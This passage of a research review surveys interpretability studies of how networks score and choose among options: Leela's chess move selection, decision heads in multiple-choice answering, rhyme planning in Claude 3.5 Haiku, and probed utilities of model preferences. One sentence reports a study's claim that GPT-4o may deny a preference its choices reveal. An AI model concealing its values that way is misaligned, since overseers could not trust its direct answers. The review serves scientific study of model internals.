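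It could have done so without any competition between moves. The pawn feature is in the first layer, so switching it off changes the information about the board that every later layer receives, and each move may have gained or lost independently of the others. Lin and colleagues suggest that without the pawn, White's queen looks unprotected on h3, which makes moving it more attractive, while the capture on g7 looks riskier. When they suppressed a later feature associated with a protected queen, the two queen moves gained 3.62 and 2.03 percentage points. Yet when they switched off the pawn feature, the queen's capture on d7 lost more than any other move in the table. That loss could be due to suppression by the checkmate, or to a danger that the capture doesn't address.

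Another edit targets a single option. One feature marks squares that the opponent's rook defends. Copying its activation to h7 made the checkmating square look defended, and the probability of queen takes h7 fell from 28.75% to 9.32%. This edit would be a good starting point for testing whether moves compete, because it carries no information about the pawn capture on g7. If that capture gained probability relative to an unrelated move, it would suggest that the checkmate had been suppressing the capture.

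Lin and colleagues also compared the two highest-ranked moves across many positions. For each move, they collected the 100 features with the most influence on its probability. On average, the overlap between the two sets was 7.05% of their union, or about 13 shared features. The overlap was 1.63% when BT4 strongly preferred one move and 8.39% when the two moves' probabilities were close. The overlap may be low partly because of arithmetic: if the ranking picks out features that support a move, a feature that supports one of two leading moves will usually lower the probability of the other, so it cannot rank high for both.

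Lin and colleagues' measure of how features affect later features avoids this problem because it doesn't involve the output probabilities. In positions where BT4 strongly preferred one move, switching off a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average, but changed features for the other move by only 1.8%. They conclude that the network reasons about candidate moves in parallel. The result counts against widespread mutual suppression like that in the Sokoban network. However, a selector might consist of only a few features, whose effect would hardly show in an average over thousands of pairs.

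Two other studies examine score changes that may not involve choosing between options. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Litman studied Maia-3, a network that predicts human moves, and found an attention head that suppresses "aimless" knight moves. A head could do this by detecting that a move has no purpose, without using information about how good the alternatives are.

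*Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* examines pins in the largest chess network of Ruoss and colleagues. A pinned piece cannot move because it would expose its own king. Changing the activations along a direction that represents pins often altered the predicted win percentages but rarely the recommended move. A control direction, which represents only that a king and an enemy piece stand on the same line, had a larger effect than the pin direction. Studies that intervene on a rejected move would need similar controls and would have to report the chosen move as well as its score.

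### The objection from composed problems

Some readers doubt that Leela looks ahead at all. One of them, the LessWrong user p.b., published *Evidence against Learned Search in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* in September 2024. In a comment on Jenner's post, p.b. had suggested the rule for playing a knight to g6 without looking ahead. On that view, training adds exceptions to the rule for cases such as a black knight on g2 that guards h4, or a black bishop on d2 that can drop back to h6 and block the check.

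The patching experiments show that Leela's choice of move depends on information about whether the rook can give checkmate on h4, but that information could come from a memorised pattern or from following the moves. This is a strong objection to the experiments, because patching h4 would damage the choice of a network that used a memorised pattern just as it damages Leela's.

To try to distinguish the two, p.b. used Leela's value head. If the network plays the first move of a forced checkmate because it has found the checkmate, it should also predict a win. To test this, p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the German chess composition society Schwalbe. Problem composers try to make the first move hard to guess, and their positions differ from those in ordinary games, so familiar patterns should help less. After p.b. removed problems with unusual rules, checked the solutions with Stockfish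 and kept only problems with a single winning move, 1,895 remained, including 1,274 forced checkmates in fewer than ten moves.

Leela chose the right first move in slightly more than half of the checkmate problems. Its predicted chance of winning averaged about 40% in the problems it solved, regardless of the checkmate's length, and about 30% in those it failed. Even in solved problems, the prediction dropped to about zero when White was far enough behind in material. Leela also solved longer checkmates more often than shorter ones, whereas a player who calculates would find the longer ones harder. p.b. thinks these results rule out deliberate calculation as a substantial source of Leela's strength, but not occasional look-ahead.

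A co-author of the look-ahead paper replied that the problems were probably too hard. Leela may often have picked the right first move because it looked natural, without noticing why it wins, and the paper had used the weaker network to exclude such cases. p.b. had considered filtering the problems this way but expected people to object that it would select for positions transformers are bad at. The co-author agreed that look-ahead may contribute only a little to Leela's strength and that most of Leela's parameters probably store knowledge and patterns, but did not agree that the results rule out a larger role.

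The two also disagreed about what counts as a pattern. In the discussion under Jenner's post, one of the paper's authors argued that a rule could apply to one set of squares, to all rook checkmates on the h-file, or to checkmates by any piece, with no sharp boundary between such rules and a general procedure. p.b. considered the breadth of the rule irrelevant, because a network that looks ahead can find a combination that never occurred in training by following the moves and examining the resulting position.

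Lin and colleagues' results on puzzle length differ from p.b.'s. On ordinary Lichess puzzles, BT4's accuracy fell from 99.6% for checkmates in one move to 77.6% for those in four and 70.7% for those in five. p.b. expected this pattern from a network that calculates. But accuracy would fall with length even without calculation if a puzzle counts as solved only when every move is right. A network that gets each move right 93% of the time would solve about 70% of five-move puzzles.

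A network needs only relative scores to choose a move, so it could score the right move above all others and still fail the value-head test by predicting a loss. The policy and value heads also process the activations separately and, as Sandmann and colleagues found, can give conflicting outputs for the same puzzle. The low win predictions are therefore evidence that Leela often doesn't calculate the line it starts through to the end, but they provide little evidence about whether it compares that line with others.

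### Applying the four tests

Leela's logits for rejected moves, whether read at the output or through the logit lens, are only propensities. Cruz's patching results suggest that the logit for the runner-up move also draws on information about the moves that would follow it, which is some evidence that Leela passes the first test. Clearer evidence would be a probe that decodes an evaluation of line B from the middle layers in puzzles where Leela plays A, and that does much worse on a random network.

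On the second test, a few results suggest that the network can represent a better move than the one it plays. Cruz found that L12H12 strongly favours the squares of the puzzle's solution even when Leela ranks another first move higher. Sandmann and colleagues found solutions that rank first in an intermediate layer but not in the late layers. But a connection between two squares is not a score for a move. Output scores can also fail to match move quality even in very short lines, since BT4 ranked the checkmate in one move second.

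The third test requires raising a rejected option's score, while Cruz's patches lower the scores of A or B. An experimenter could use the same puzzles to do the reverse, starting from the corrupted board, where neither move scores highly, and restoring the original activations on 3B alone. If B's logit rose and Leela began to play B once that logit exceeded the leading move's, the information on that square would count as part of a score that affects the choice. Lin and colleagues did make BT4 switch to a move it had ranked second, but their edit also changed the competing moves' logits.

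L12H12 is the best-studied candidate for the fourth test, but in the two-line puzzles it carries information within each line and does not bring the two lines' scores together. The policy head cannot bring them together either. The simplest account that fits these experiments is that Leela evaluates several moves in parallel and compares them only at the output, in a step its engineers added. A patch on line B that changed the ratio between A and an unrelated move would be evidence against this account, provided the patch had not disturbed A's own squares.

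## How language models pick an answer in multiple-choice questions

A multiple-choice question lists the options in the input, whereas Leela has to produce its own candidate moves. Each listed option has its own tokens, so researchers know where to look for its score and can edit that score separately. With Leela, they can only infer where it represents its candidate moves. In most of the studies below, the options are labeled A to D, and the prompt ends where the answer letter should come next, for example with "Answer: (". The model makes its choice at this final position.

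In these language models, each position in the text can only take in information from earlier positions. The activations at the end of option A can therefore depend on the question and on A, but not on B, C or D, while those at the end of D can depend on all four options. If a model compares A with D, it has to do so at D or later.

### Finding the letter in Chinchilla

In *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied Chinchilla, a DeepMind language model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and 64 attention heads per layer. They used exam questions from six subjects in the MMLU benchmark where Chinchilla did well. They examined how the model gets from the text of the correct answer to its letter, leaving aside how it works out which answer is correct.

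Smaller models of Chinchilla's generation could not match the correct answer to its letter. A version of Chinchilla with 7 billion parameters scored 26% on MMLU when judged by the letter it gave, about the same as guessing, but 32% when judged by the text of the answer. The large version scored 68% by letter and 65% by text. The small version failed even when the question only asked which option matched a given word fragment.

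Lieberum and colleagues calculated how much each attention head and feedforward layer directly adds to the logit of the correct letter, relative to the average of the four letters. Forty-five components, 32 of them heads, accounted for 80% of the total positive contribution. When the researchers replaced the outputs of all 45 on one question with their outputs on another, the model mostly gave the letter that was correct for the second question.

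The most interesting of these components are the correct-letter heads, which attend from the final position to the letter of the right answer and copy it to the output. But the letter B comes before the text of option B, so the activations at the letter cannot show whether that text is right. To find out how the heads pick the letter, Lieberum and colleagues split each query and key into its average over many questions and its deviation from that average:

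q·k = q̄·k̄ + q̄·Δk + Δq·k̄ + Δq·Δk

Only the last term differed between the correct letter and the others. If the keys marked the correct answer, the second term would have differed too. The query therefore already specifies which item to fetch, such as the second in the list, and each key indicates which item its letter is. The network has already chosen the answer before the correct-letter heads look up its letter.

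The query gets this information from heads that Lieberum and colleagues call content gatherers, which attend from the final position to the last tokens of the right answer's text. The most prominent is L24H18. Copying its output from another question changed which letter the correct-letter heads attended to. Content gatherers sometimes split their attention between the ends of several answers, so if Chinchilla compares its options, these heads are a likely place for the comparison. Lieberum and colleagues examined them only briefly and did not determine how their queries form.

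Lieberum and colleagues found that three dimensions captured 65–80% of the variation in the correct-letter heads' queries and keys, and that attention computed from these dimensions worked as well as the original. The keys for the four letters formed clusters at the corners of a tetrahedron. They then tested how far their account of these heads generalises. Changing the separators between options made no significant difference. With random capital letters in place of A to D, the three dimensions recovered only a third to a half of the model's loss, the measure of how well it predicts the answer. With numbers as labels, Chinchilla did badly at the task itself. The three dimensions seem to encode both an item's place in the list and something specific to the letters A to D.

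### Selection in newer models

Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, applied the logit lens and activation patching to a task in which the prompt states an object's colour and then asks for it. They found that a few components select and promote the answer letter. For unusual prompts, a further stage aligns the prediction with the labels in use. Only the selecting components are candidates for the fourth test.

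Tulchinskii and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, found attention heads they call select-and-copy heads in every model they tested. These heads attend strongly to the newline after the correct option, where the model has finished processing the option's text. The researchers score each option by how well a head's query aligns with the key at the newline after that option. This score often identifies the right answer more accurately than the model's own output does. Zeroing the outputs of all these heads in the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3.1 reduced its accuracy to nearly chance. The researchers removed the same number of random heads as a control and concluded that the select-and-copy heads are causally responsible.

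*MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark for interpretability methods that includes multiple-choice questions. One part tests whether a method can locate a particular variable in the activations, such as the right answer's place in the list. If the method has located it correctly, changing the variable from "second" to "fourth" should make the model answer D. The best method used labelled examples to learn where the variable is. Features from sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to split activations into simpler parts, did no better than individual neurons. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that methods with non-linear components did substantially better in a later competition on the benchmark. However, as with probes, a more flexible method also has more scope to construct the variable instead of finding it in the activations.

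According to the benchmark results summarised in *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026), models may answer multiple-choice questions by first working out the right answer's position in the list and then retrieving the letter at that position. Because the position is a result of the selection, finding it does not show whether the rejected options had scores.

### A judgement at each option

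Wong and colleagues looked for these option scores in Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (8 billion). Using school science questions, they trained a linear probe on the models' activations at the newline after each option to predict whether that option was right. The probe's accuracy rose through the middle layers and then stayed high. Without retraining, the probe also ranked the right option first in every question of a colour task, across the middle and late layers of both models.

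A second probe, trained to predict which of the four options the model would choose, succeeded at the newline after the last option, before the model reached the word "Answer". When Wong and colleagues reassigned the letters without moving the texts, the probe at this newline still identified the chosen option's position in the list, but not its new letter. Just before the output, it identified the new letter instead of the position. The models seem to identify the chosen option first and attach a letter to it later, a step known as symbol binding.

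To test whether the models use the scores for individual options, Wong and colleagues altered questions so that a different letter became correct, by swapping either the letters or the texts of two options. They then set the activations at the two options' newlines to their values in the original question, but only along the direction the first probe had found. The table shows how much of the drop in the original letter's logit this reversed.

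| Model | What was exchanged | Options matched by letter | Options matched by text |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Letters | 87% | −1% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Texts | 75% | −28% |
| Qwen3 8B | Letters | 45% | 5% |
| Qwen3 8B | Texts | 38% | 0% |

Wong and colleagues infer that the direction is tied to the letter. But the results would look much the same if the direction recorded only whether an option is right. Matching by text would then replace one high score with another, because the text is right in both versions of the question. Matching by letter would give a wrong option a high score and the right option a low one, which should change the answer. This reading explains the values near zero, but not the −28%. On either reading, the scores at the newlines affect the choice.

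Patching the winner's identity had a negligible effect at the newline after the last option and a large effect only at the opening bracket just before the output. One explanation is that the model selects again from the individual options at the final position, without using the earlier record of the winner. The earlier record may also exist in several places, in which case patching only one of them would have little effect.

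### One score per option

In *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) examined what happens at the final position. For 489 factual questions, they wrote prompts that argue for a particular wrong answer before listing the options. Among questions the models otherwise answered correctly, these prompts led to wrong answers 34% of the time for Gemma 3 and up to 63% for OLMo 2. The prompts are useful for studying selection because they can change the model's choice while the question and options stay the same.

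Sun and colleagues copied the output of one head at a time from the run without persuasion into the run with it. In each of four models, one or two heads in the middle layers had by far the largest effect. The researchers call these decision heads. They then copied only the attention weights of these heads, leaving the value vectors unchanged. The table shows how many percentage points each intervention added to the probability of the right answer.

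| Model | Decision head | Whole output copied | Attention weights copied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | L17H24 | 47.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | L29H11 | 65.9 | 56.9 |
| OLMo 2 7B | L18H19 | 36.4 | 27.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H29 | 28.0 | 19.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | L24H31 | 36.0 | 28.2 |

The attention weights account for roughly 70% to 90% of the effect. The newline after each option already contains information about which option it is, and the head copies this information from wherever it attends.

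Sun and colleagues found that they could approximate the attention score of each position j as

score(j) ≈ c · a · s(j)

where c is a constant, a depends only on the query and s(j) depends only on the activations at position j. The query factor a was positive in every prompt they checked. It therefore makes the attention sharper or flatter without changing which option ranks first, and the option scores s(j) decide the ranking. This is the opposite of Chinchilla's correct-letter heads, where the query determines which letter wins. Sun and colleagues consider their decision heads closer to the content gatherers.

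The approximation is good but not exact, agreeing with the real head on 75–80% of the three most attended positions in new factual questions. The researchers fitted it to the head's attention scores rather than to the right answers, so the fitting did not favor information about correctness unless the head used it.

### One question, step by step

The example question is "Which planet is closest to the Sun?", with the options (A) Venus, (B) Mercury, (C) Mars and (D) Jupiter. The numbers in this example are invented. The first steps follow the newer models, and the last step follows Chinchilla.

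As the model processes the options, it stores a score at the newline after each one: 2 for Venus, 3 for Mercury, 0.5 for Mars and 0 for Jupiter. At the final position, the decision head multiplies each score by the same number, say 2, which gives 4, 6, 1 and 0. The attention softmax turns these into weights of 12%, 87%, 0.6% and 0.2%. The head then passes on a mixture of the four option identities, mostly "second option".

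This mixture becomes the query of a correct-letter head. If the keys form a regular tetrahedron around their average, each key has a cosine of −1/3 with the other three. Suppose a perfect match scores 6. B then scores 5.0, A scores −1.1, and C and D score about −2.0. The second softmax gives B 99.6% of the attention, and the head raises the logit of B at the output. A scores above C and D only because the decision head gave some attention to Venus. A head that only looks up the winner can therefore still give rejected letters graded scores, left over from an earlier comparison.

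If an added passage argues for Venus and raises its score from 2 to 4, Venus gets 88% of the decision head's attention and Mercury gets 12%. The model now answers A, even though Mercury's score has not changed.

### Comparison or a marked winner

The strongest reason to call this a comparison is that the attention softmax, in the middle of the network, takes a learned score for each option and normalises these scores across the options.

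However, the model may already have marked the right option when the head reads it. A mark at the end of Venus can record whether Venus fits the question, though not that Venus beats Mercury. If the model checks each option separately and marks exactly one as correct, the head only has to find the mark. The model can also take earlier options into account when it processes later ones. Lieberum and colleagues describe a possible scheme in which a letter gets no attention if the right answer has already appeared, and otherwise gets more attention for each wrong answer before it. They think one head in Chinchilla may use something similar. Wong and colleagues found related signs in their models, where the activations at a letter depend on whether the previous option was right.

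An experimenter could tell the two accounts apart by raising the score of one rejected option in small steps, leaving the other scores alone, and recording when the answer changes. In the example, Venus needs to gain slightly more than 1. If the model compares graded scores, the required increase should be small for questions with a close rival and large for easy ones. If it gives each option a yes-or-no mark, the increase should be about the same for every question.

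None of these studies ran this experiment, though Sun and colleagues came close. They added a fixed amount to the score of one option in the decision heads' keys and counted how often the model chose that option. They tried each of the four options in turn, so an intervention with no effect would give 25%. At the strength they report in detail, the model chose the raised option in 56% of cases for Llama, 76% for Gemma, 88% for OLMo and 90% for Qwen, where they edited both heads. Random directions left the rate at about 25%. But before adding the amount, they removed the score component from every key, including the favourite's, so the raised option never had to overtake the favourite's real score. Repeating the experiment without this removal would provide the missing measurement.

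Another test could use the order of the options. *Artifacts or Abduction* (2024) reports that language models often pick the right answer without seeing the question. One explanation it considers is that models relate the options to each other. For example, if three answers are odd numbers and one is even, the even one may stand out. When the even number comes first, the model has not yet processed the other options, so the score at that position cannot reflect that it is the only even number. If the model still picks it for that reason, it must relate the options at a later position. An investigator could then check whether this information reaches the decision head through its query, which the approximation by Sun and colleagues treats as neutral between options.

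### Letter and position bias

In *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found that a language model's choice depends on the order and labels of the options as well as their content. They attribute this mainly to token bias, a preference for certain letters whatever option they stand for, and partly to position bias, a preference for certain places in the list. Their correction method, PriDe, estimates a model's preference for each letter and removes it from the predictions, without needing the right answers.

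Researchers disagree about how much of the bias comes from the letters and how much from position. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (2024) repeated an experiment by Zheng and colleagues and found that the results varied too much between models to rule out position bias. It also replaced the letters with rare symbols that have no natural order, but the models remained biased, and shuffling the symbols changed the bias unpredictably. *Benchmarking the Pedagogical Knowledge of Large Language Models* (2025) moved the correct answer through all four positions and found that some models avoided D. The experiment could not separate the two causes because the letter and position changed together.

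Such a bias could act on the option scores or on the letters after the selection. A preference that multiplies a letter's probability by a fixed factor is equivalent to adding a constant to its logit. If A has a logit of 1.0 and B has 1.3, adding 0.5 to A changes the answer from B to A, but if B has 4.0, the answer stays B. This kind of bias therefore mostly affects close decisions.

Chinchilla has components that could produce a bias toward particular letters. Some heads attend mostly to one fixed letter whatever the answer is, and most of the 13 feedforward layers in the group of 45 components favour one or two letters. Tulchinskii and colleagues also found that the heads' scores are often more accurate than the final answer, which suggests that something interferes after the selection. In Qwen2.5-VL, a model that also processes images, the labels seem to affect attention directly. *Unexplored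 flaws in multiple-choice VQA make benchmarking unreliable* (2025) identifies four heads that consistently concentrate on a single label, though how strongly depends on the set of labels.

Sun and colleagues recomputed the attention of the decision heads without rotary position encoding, the component that makes attention depend on the distance between tokens. In the factual questions, the option with the most attention stayed the same in at least 98.6% of prompts. If position bias acts through these heads, it probably comes from the activations they read rather than from their use of distance.

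A network can be biased and still compare options. The Sokoban network, for example, has a built-in preference for one direction but still selects between competing routes. With a bias, though, the highest-scoring option is not always the one that the model's knowledge supports.

### What the scores measure

These models pass the first of the four tests more clearly than Leela does, because the network itself computes the attention scores of the rejected options, so the scores cannot be artifacts of a probe. None of these studies reports whether the second-best answer scores higher than the third, which would be useful to know.

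The evidence is mixed on the second test, which is whether the scores track quality. Wong and colleagues describe the target of their first probe sometimes as the right option and sometimes as the one the model will choose, so we can't tell from their result whether the probe detects how good an option is or how likely the model is to choose it.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the decision heads also respond to legitimate evidence. For each model, they used 500 pairs of prompts in which the first leaves the answer open and the second adds the information that settles it. Copying a single head's output from the second prompt into the first switched the model to the right answer in 45% of pairs for Llama, 47% for Gemma and 40% for OLMo. Copying the outputs of Qwen's two heads separately did so in only 6% and 1% of pairs, although both shifted the logits towards the right answer.

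But the same scores also rise when a passage argues for a wrong answer, apparently partly because the passage mentions that answer. When the researchers replaced names in the passages with descriptions, such as "the Father of History" for Herodotus, the share of wrong answers fell from 47% to 34% for Llama and from 54% to 27% for Qwen. The passages still led the models to wrong answers quite often without the names, so the scores depend on more than how often an option is mentioned.

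The models also appear to retain information about the right answer when they choose the wrong one. Linear probes could distinguish the right option from the one the passage supported, using the same activations that the decision heads use to compute their keys. Sun and colleagues then trained a small correction to this computation. It raised accuracy under persuasion by 12 to 41 percentage points and preserved at least 95% of the answers that were correct without persuasion. It also helped against a type of argument left out of its training. The correction may partly have learned to recognise options that a passage supports. Still, the option score is probably best described as a propensity to choose an option, which usually follows the option's quality, and the activations used to compute the keys probably contain better information about which option is right.

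On the third test, the experiments by Sun and colleagues and by Wong and colleagues do change the model's choice, but both alter the favourite's score as well as the rejected option's.

The decision heads are good candidates for the selector that the fourth test requires. When Sun and colleagues changed the outputs of earlier layers at the options, the model's answers changed, but holding the decision heads' attention fixed suppressed most of this effect. Copying only the resulting attention weights into an unmodified run reproduced much of it. The changes therefore affect the answer largely through these heads' attention. Experimenters can also easily disable the selection without destroying the scores, because the model processes text from left to right, so changes at the final position can't alter the activations at the options.

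These findings concern models that answer immediately with a letter. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the same heads select answers in free-form text, and Wong and colleagues note that models may use other strategies when they write out their reasoning first.

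## Scores for unlisted options and preferences in language models

A request for a poem doesn't list the words that could end each line, so if a language model scores several such words, it has to come up with them itself, as Leela does with its moves. Three findings are easy to confuse: that several candidates are active at once, that likelier or better candidates are more active, and that these differences in activation determine which candidate the model outputs. For example, a model might activate every rhyming word equally and then select one based on the rest of the line. It might also compute graded scores that its later layers never use.

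### Rhymes that are active before the line begins

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, studied Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They trained a replacement for its feedforward layers that consists of 30 million features. Many of these have a recognisable meaning, like the features that Lin and colleagues found in BT4. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," Haiku continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were both active at the newline token after the first line, before Haiku had written any of the second. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

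When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Haiku wrote a line that led up to "habit". The middle of the line changed too, because the "rabbit" features had been promoting comparisons such as "like a". In a random sample of 25 other poems, the researchers injected a feature for "rabbit" or "green" instead, and the line ended with the injected word in 70% of cases. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied, either because the replacement network misses some or because Haiku does not always plan.

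Several candidates can be active at once, at least in the carrot poem. The poem does not show that their activations are graded. To test this, researchers would have to measure the activations of several candidate rhymes in many poems and check whether the most active one usually ends the line.

The injections do show that making a word active enough can change the ending. This is close to the third of the four tests, but the injected word was not one of the candidates the model had rejected. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light," the "green" feature produced a line ending in "green", which does not rhyme. Rhyme therefore seems to matter when Haiku activates its candidates, but a strong enough candidate can win without rhyming. However, Jacopin (2026) points out in *Planning or Improvisation?* that Lindsey and colleagues give no figure for the strength of their steering. If an injected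 word narrowly beat the natural candidate, that would be good evidence that the model compares candidates, but a word that wins only at many times the normal activation might override the others without any comparison.

Suppressing "rabbit" does not show that "rabbit" and "habit" compete, either. If "rabbit" has a score of 3 and "habit" has 2, removing "rabbit" makes "habit" the top option even though its score hasn't changed. Competition like that in the Sokoban network would make the "habit" features more active once "rabbit" is suppressed. Both words also receive input from the features for the rhyme, which would make them rise and fall together. The method could also easily miss a selector, because it traces how features influence each other but takes the attention patterns as given. Heads that select by attention, like those that pick answers to multiple-choice questions, would not show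 up as selectors.

### Replications in other models

Jacopin tried to reproduce the result in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. When prompts stopped just before the rhyming word, injecting another word had an effect almost only at the last token. Only two of the seven combinations of model, features and rhyme he tested made the injected word probable enough to change the text.

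He then steered at the newline and let the models write the whole line. In 703 of 720 samples, the injected word became the first word of the line, and the rhyme did not change. This is consistent with the feature promoting a word immediately rather than storing it for later.

Jacopin had chosen features by the words they promote, which favours features of this kind, whereas Lindsey and colleagues had traced theirs back from the rhyme. He therefore ran another test that uses no features. He replaced all activations at the newline, in every layer, with those from a poem whose preceding line ended on a different rhyme. Only 11 of 1,260 lines switched to the new rhyme, compared with 4 without the replacement. However, the models still had access to the original rhyme at the end of the preceding line. These models are therefore unlikely to store their plan at the newline, but they might store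 it elsewhere. Jacopin treats his results as limiting where the original finding applies, not as refuting it.

Size probably explains much of the difference. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that steering rhyme features at the end of the first line changed the rhyme in Qwen3 models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. About 40% of the steered lines matched the new rhyme, but the models rhymed only about 60% of the time even without steering. *What's the plan?* (2026) also describes planning circuits in other models that resemble those in Haiku.

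*Where's the Plan?* (2026) describes probes trained on 1,000 couplets to predict the rhyming word. The probes did clearly better at the newline than at other positions only in the largest Qwen3 and Llama 3 models. They showed no clear advantage at the newline in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, although steering worked in a model of that size. The two results are compatible if that model stores the rhyme at the end of the first line.

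These replications test whether a model settles on a rhyme in advance, which it could do with only one candidate. The probes learned to predict the word that ended the line, so, like the probes for the Sokoban agent's plans, they were not trained to recognise candidates the model did not select.

### Sports and numbers

Rejected candidates are easier to measure when a question has a one-word answer. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers read its activations just before the answer with a refined logit lens, which estimates how much the activations would, on average over many texts, push the model towards producing each word now or later. In the sport example, "Soccer" ranked high and was the model's answer. Across 14 categories,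 the lens usually ranked ten candidate answers in much the same order as the model's output did, and the agreement grew in later layers.

The losing candidates therefore have graded scores, even though nobody listed them as options. But the lens is defined by its effect on the output, so these scores are propensities by construction and should agree with the output to some extent.

The researchers then exchanged the components for "Soccer" and "Rugby" in the activations, and the model answered "Rugby". In a larger set of swaps, the new word reached the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials, after starting outside the top ten. This is good evidence that the activations along these directions affect the answer. However, each swap lowers the original word's component as well as raising the new word's.

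A model's internal activity may show little sign of a rejected option. In another experiment, the model was told that its last choice had made it happy or sad and asked to consider repeating the choice or switching. The prompt named both strategies, but only the one that suited the outcome appeared strongly in the lens. The model may have already suppressed the other strategy, or may never have scored it.

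*When Every Choice Is Correct* (2026) uses the prompt "Give me a number between 1 and 30". All 30 numbers are equally correct, so if a model favours 17 over 12, that can only reflect a propensity. The study edits the model's activations before the model processes a first digit that several numbers share, such as the 1 in 12 and 17. The visible text up to and including that digit is the same with and without the edit, so if the second digit changes, the cause must be something the model carried forward internally, such as a preference for one full number over another.

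### Utilities fitted to choices

A model could have a measure of how good an outcome is that it reuses in many different choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, looked for such a measure in 23 language models. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property, and had the models choose between two at a time.

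They then fitted a utility to each outcome. The utility varies from one choice to the next, following a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing outcome x over outcome y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a number. If x's mean is higher by 1 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84% of the time. With variances of 2, the same difference gives only 69%.

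The utilities predicted choices more accurately for larger models. Larger models also made fewer circular choices, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x, and in the largest, fewer than 1% of the sampled triples were circular. But consistent choices do not require internal scores. If a model always chose the outcome with more money, a utility function would fit its choices perfectly, whether or not the model represented how good either outcome was.

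Mazeika and colleagues trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations. The probes predicted the model's choices more accurately in larger models, where their accuracy approached that of utilities fitted directly to those choices. This suggests that larger models represent something like a graded score for each outcome. However, larger models also represent the content of a text in more detail, which makes it easier for a probe to compute the utility from that content, even if the model doesn't represent the utility itself.

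Even a perfect probe of this kind could not show that a model compares two outcomes. Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, explains why, using probes that predict which of two replies a person preferred. If h(x) and h(y) are the activations for the two options and w is the probe's direction, then

w · (h(x) − h(y)) = w · h(x) − w · h(y)

A linear probe trained on the difference is therefore equivalent to one that scores each option separately and subtracts. Because the subtraction happens in the probe, the result would be the same even if the model never compared the options. Reported accuracy figures can also be unreliable. An earlier version of Kirin's paper reported that a linear probe picked the preferred reply 84.5% of the time, but a new measurement on the same model and data gave about 61%.

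### Order, wording and persona

Critics object that such preferences depend too much on how researchers ask for them. Mazeika and colleagues presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers. This removes a constant preference for the first or second position, but it can also hide how strong that preference is. Suppose a model picks x 95% of the time when x comes first and 25% when it comes second. The average is 60%, which looks like a mild preference for x, although the order affects the answer far more than the outcomes do. The objection is weaker when the average is extreme, because a model can only average 95% if it picks x at least 90% of the time in both orders. Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models gave more decisive and consistent answers.

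Reversing the order does not test other wordings, though. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the choices OpenAI's GPT-4o made between pairs of options that it would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan. They add that it may deny preferring one country's population if asked directly. They think the choices reveal a value that the direct answer conceals. One could equally conclude that the two questions elicit different answers and that neither is more fundamental. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) caution in *Randomness, Not Representation* that the format of the questions substantially affects what such studies measure.

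Mazeika and colleagues tested whether fitted utilities predict a model's answers to open questions. They asked, for instance, which painting the model would save from a fire at a particular museum, without listing any paintings. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. The utilities therefore help predict a model's choice when it has to produce the options itself, but the model still often names something else.

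A model's preferences also change with the persona it is prompted to adopt. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) measured which tasks a model would rather do, and found that the utilities of an "evil" persona correlated at −0.15 with those of the default assistant. Changing the persona should therefore change a score that tracks preferences, but not one that reflects only the content of the task.

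### Steering a preference

Gilg and colleagues fitted utilities to language models' choices between pairs of tasks from a pool of 6,000, then trained linear probes to predict those utilities. Each probe used the model's activations at the end of a prompt containing only one task, so its score did not depend on any other task. For new tasks, the predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 in Google's Gemma 3 (27 billion parameters) and 0.94 in Qwen 3.5 (122 billion). The correlations stayed above 0.83 for topics left out of training. Probes trained on a separate model that only encodes text were less accurate, so the content of the tasks probably does not account for all of the accuracy.

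The persona experiments support this. Under the default assistant persona, Gemma's probe scored harmless tasks higher than harmful ones, by 4.52 on average. Under the evil persona, it scored harmful tasks higher, by 1.15. The text-encoder probe scored harmless tasks higher under both personas. But the Gemma and Qwen probes also scored true statements higher than false ones, so the direction may represent something broader than a preference between tasks.

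To test whether the score affects the choice, Gilg and colleagues added the probe's direction to the tokens of one task in Gemma and subtracted it from the tokens of the other. The model chose the first task between about 1% and 99% of the time, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering with the probe's direction also worked under six other personas, which supports the idea that the score is reusable.

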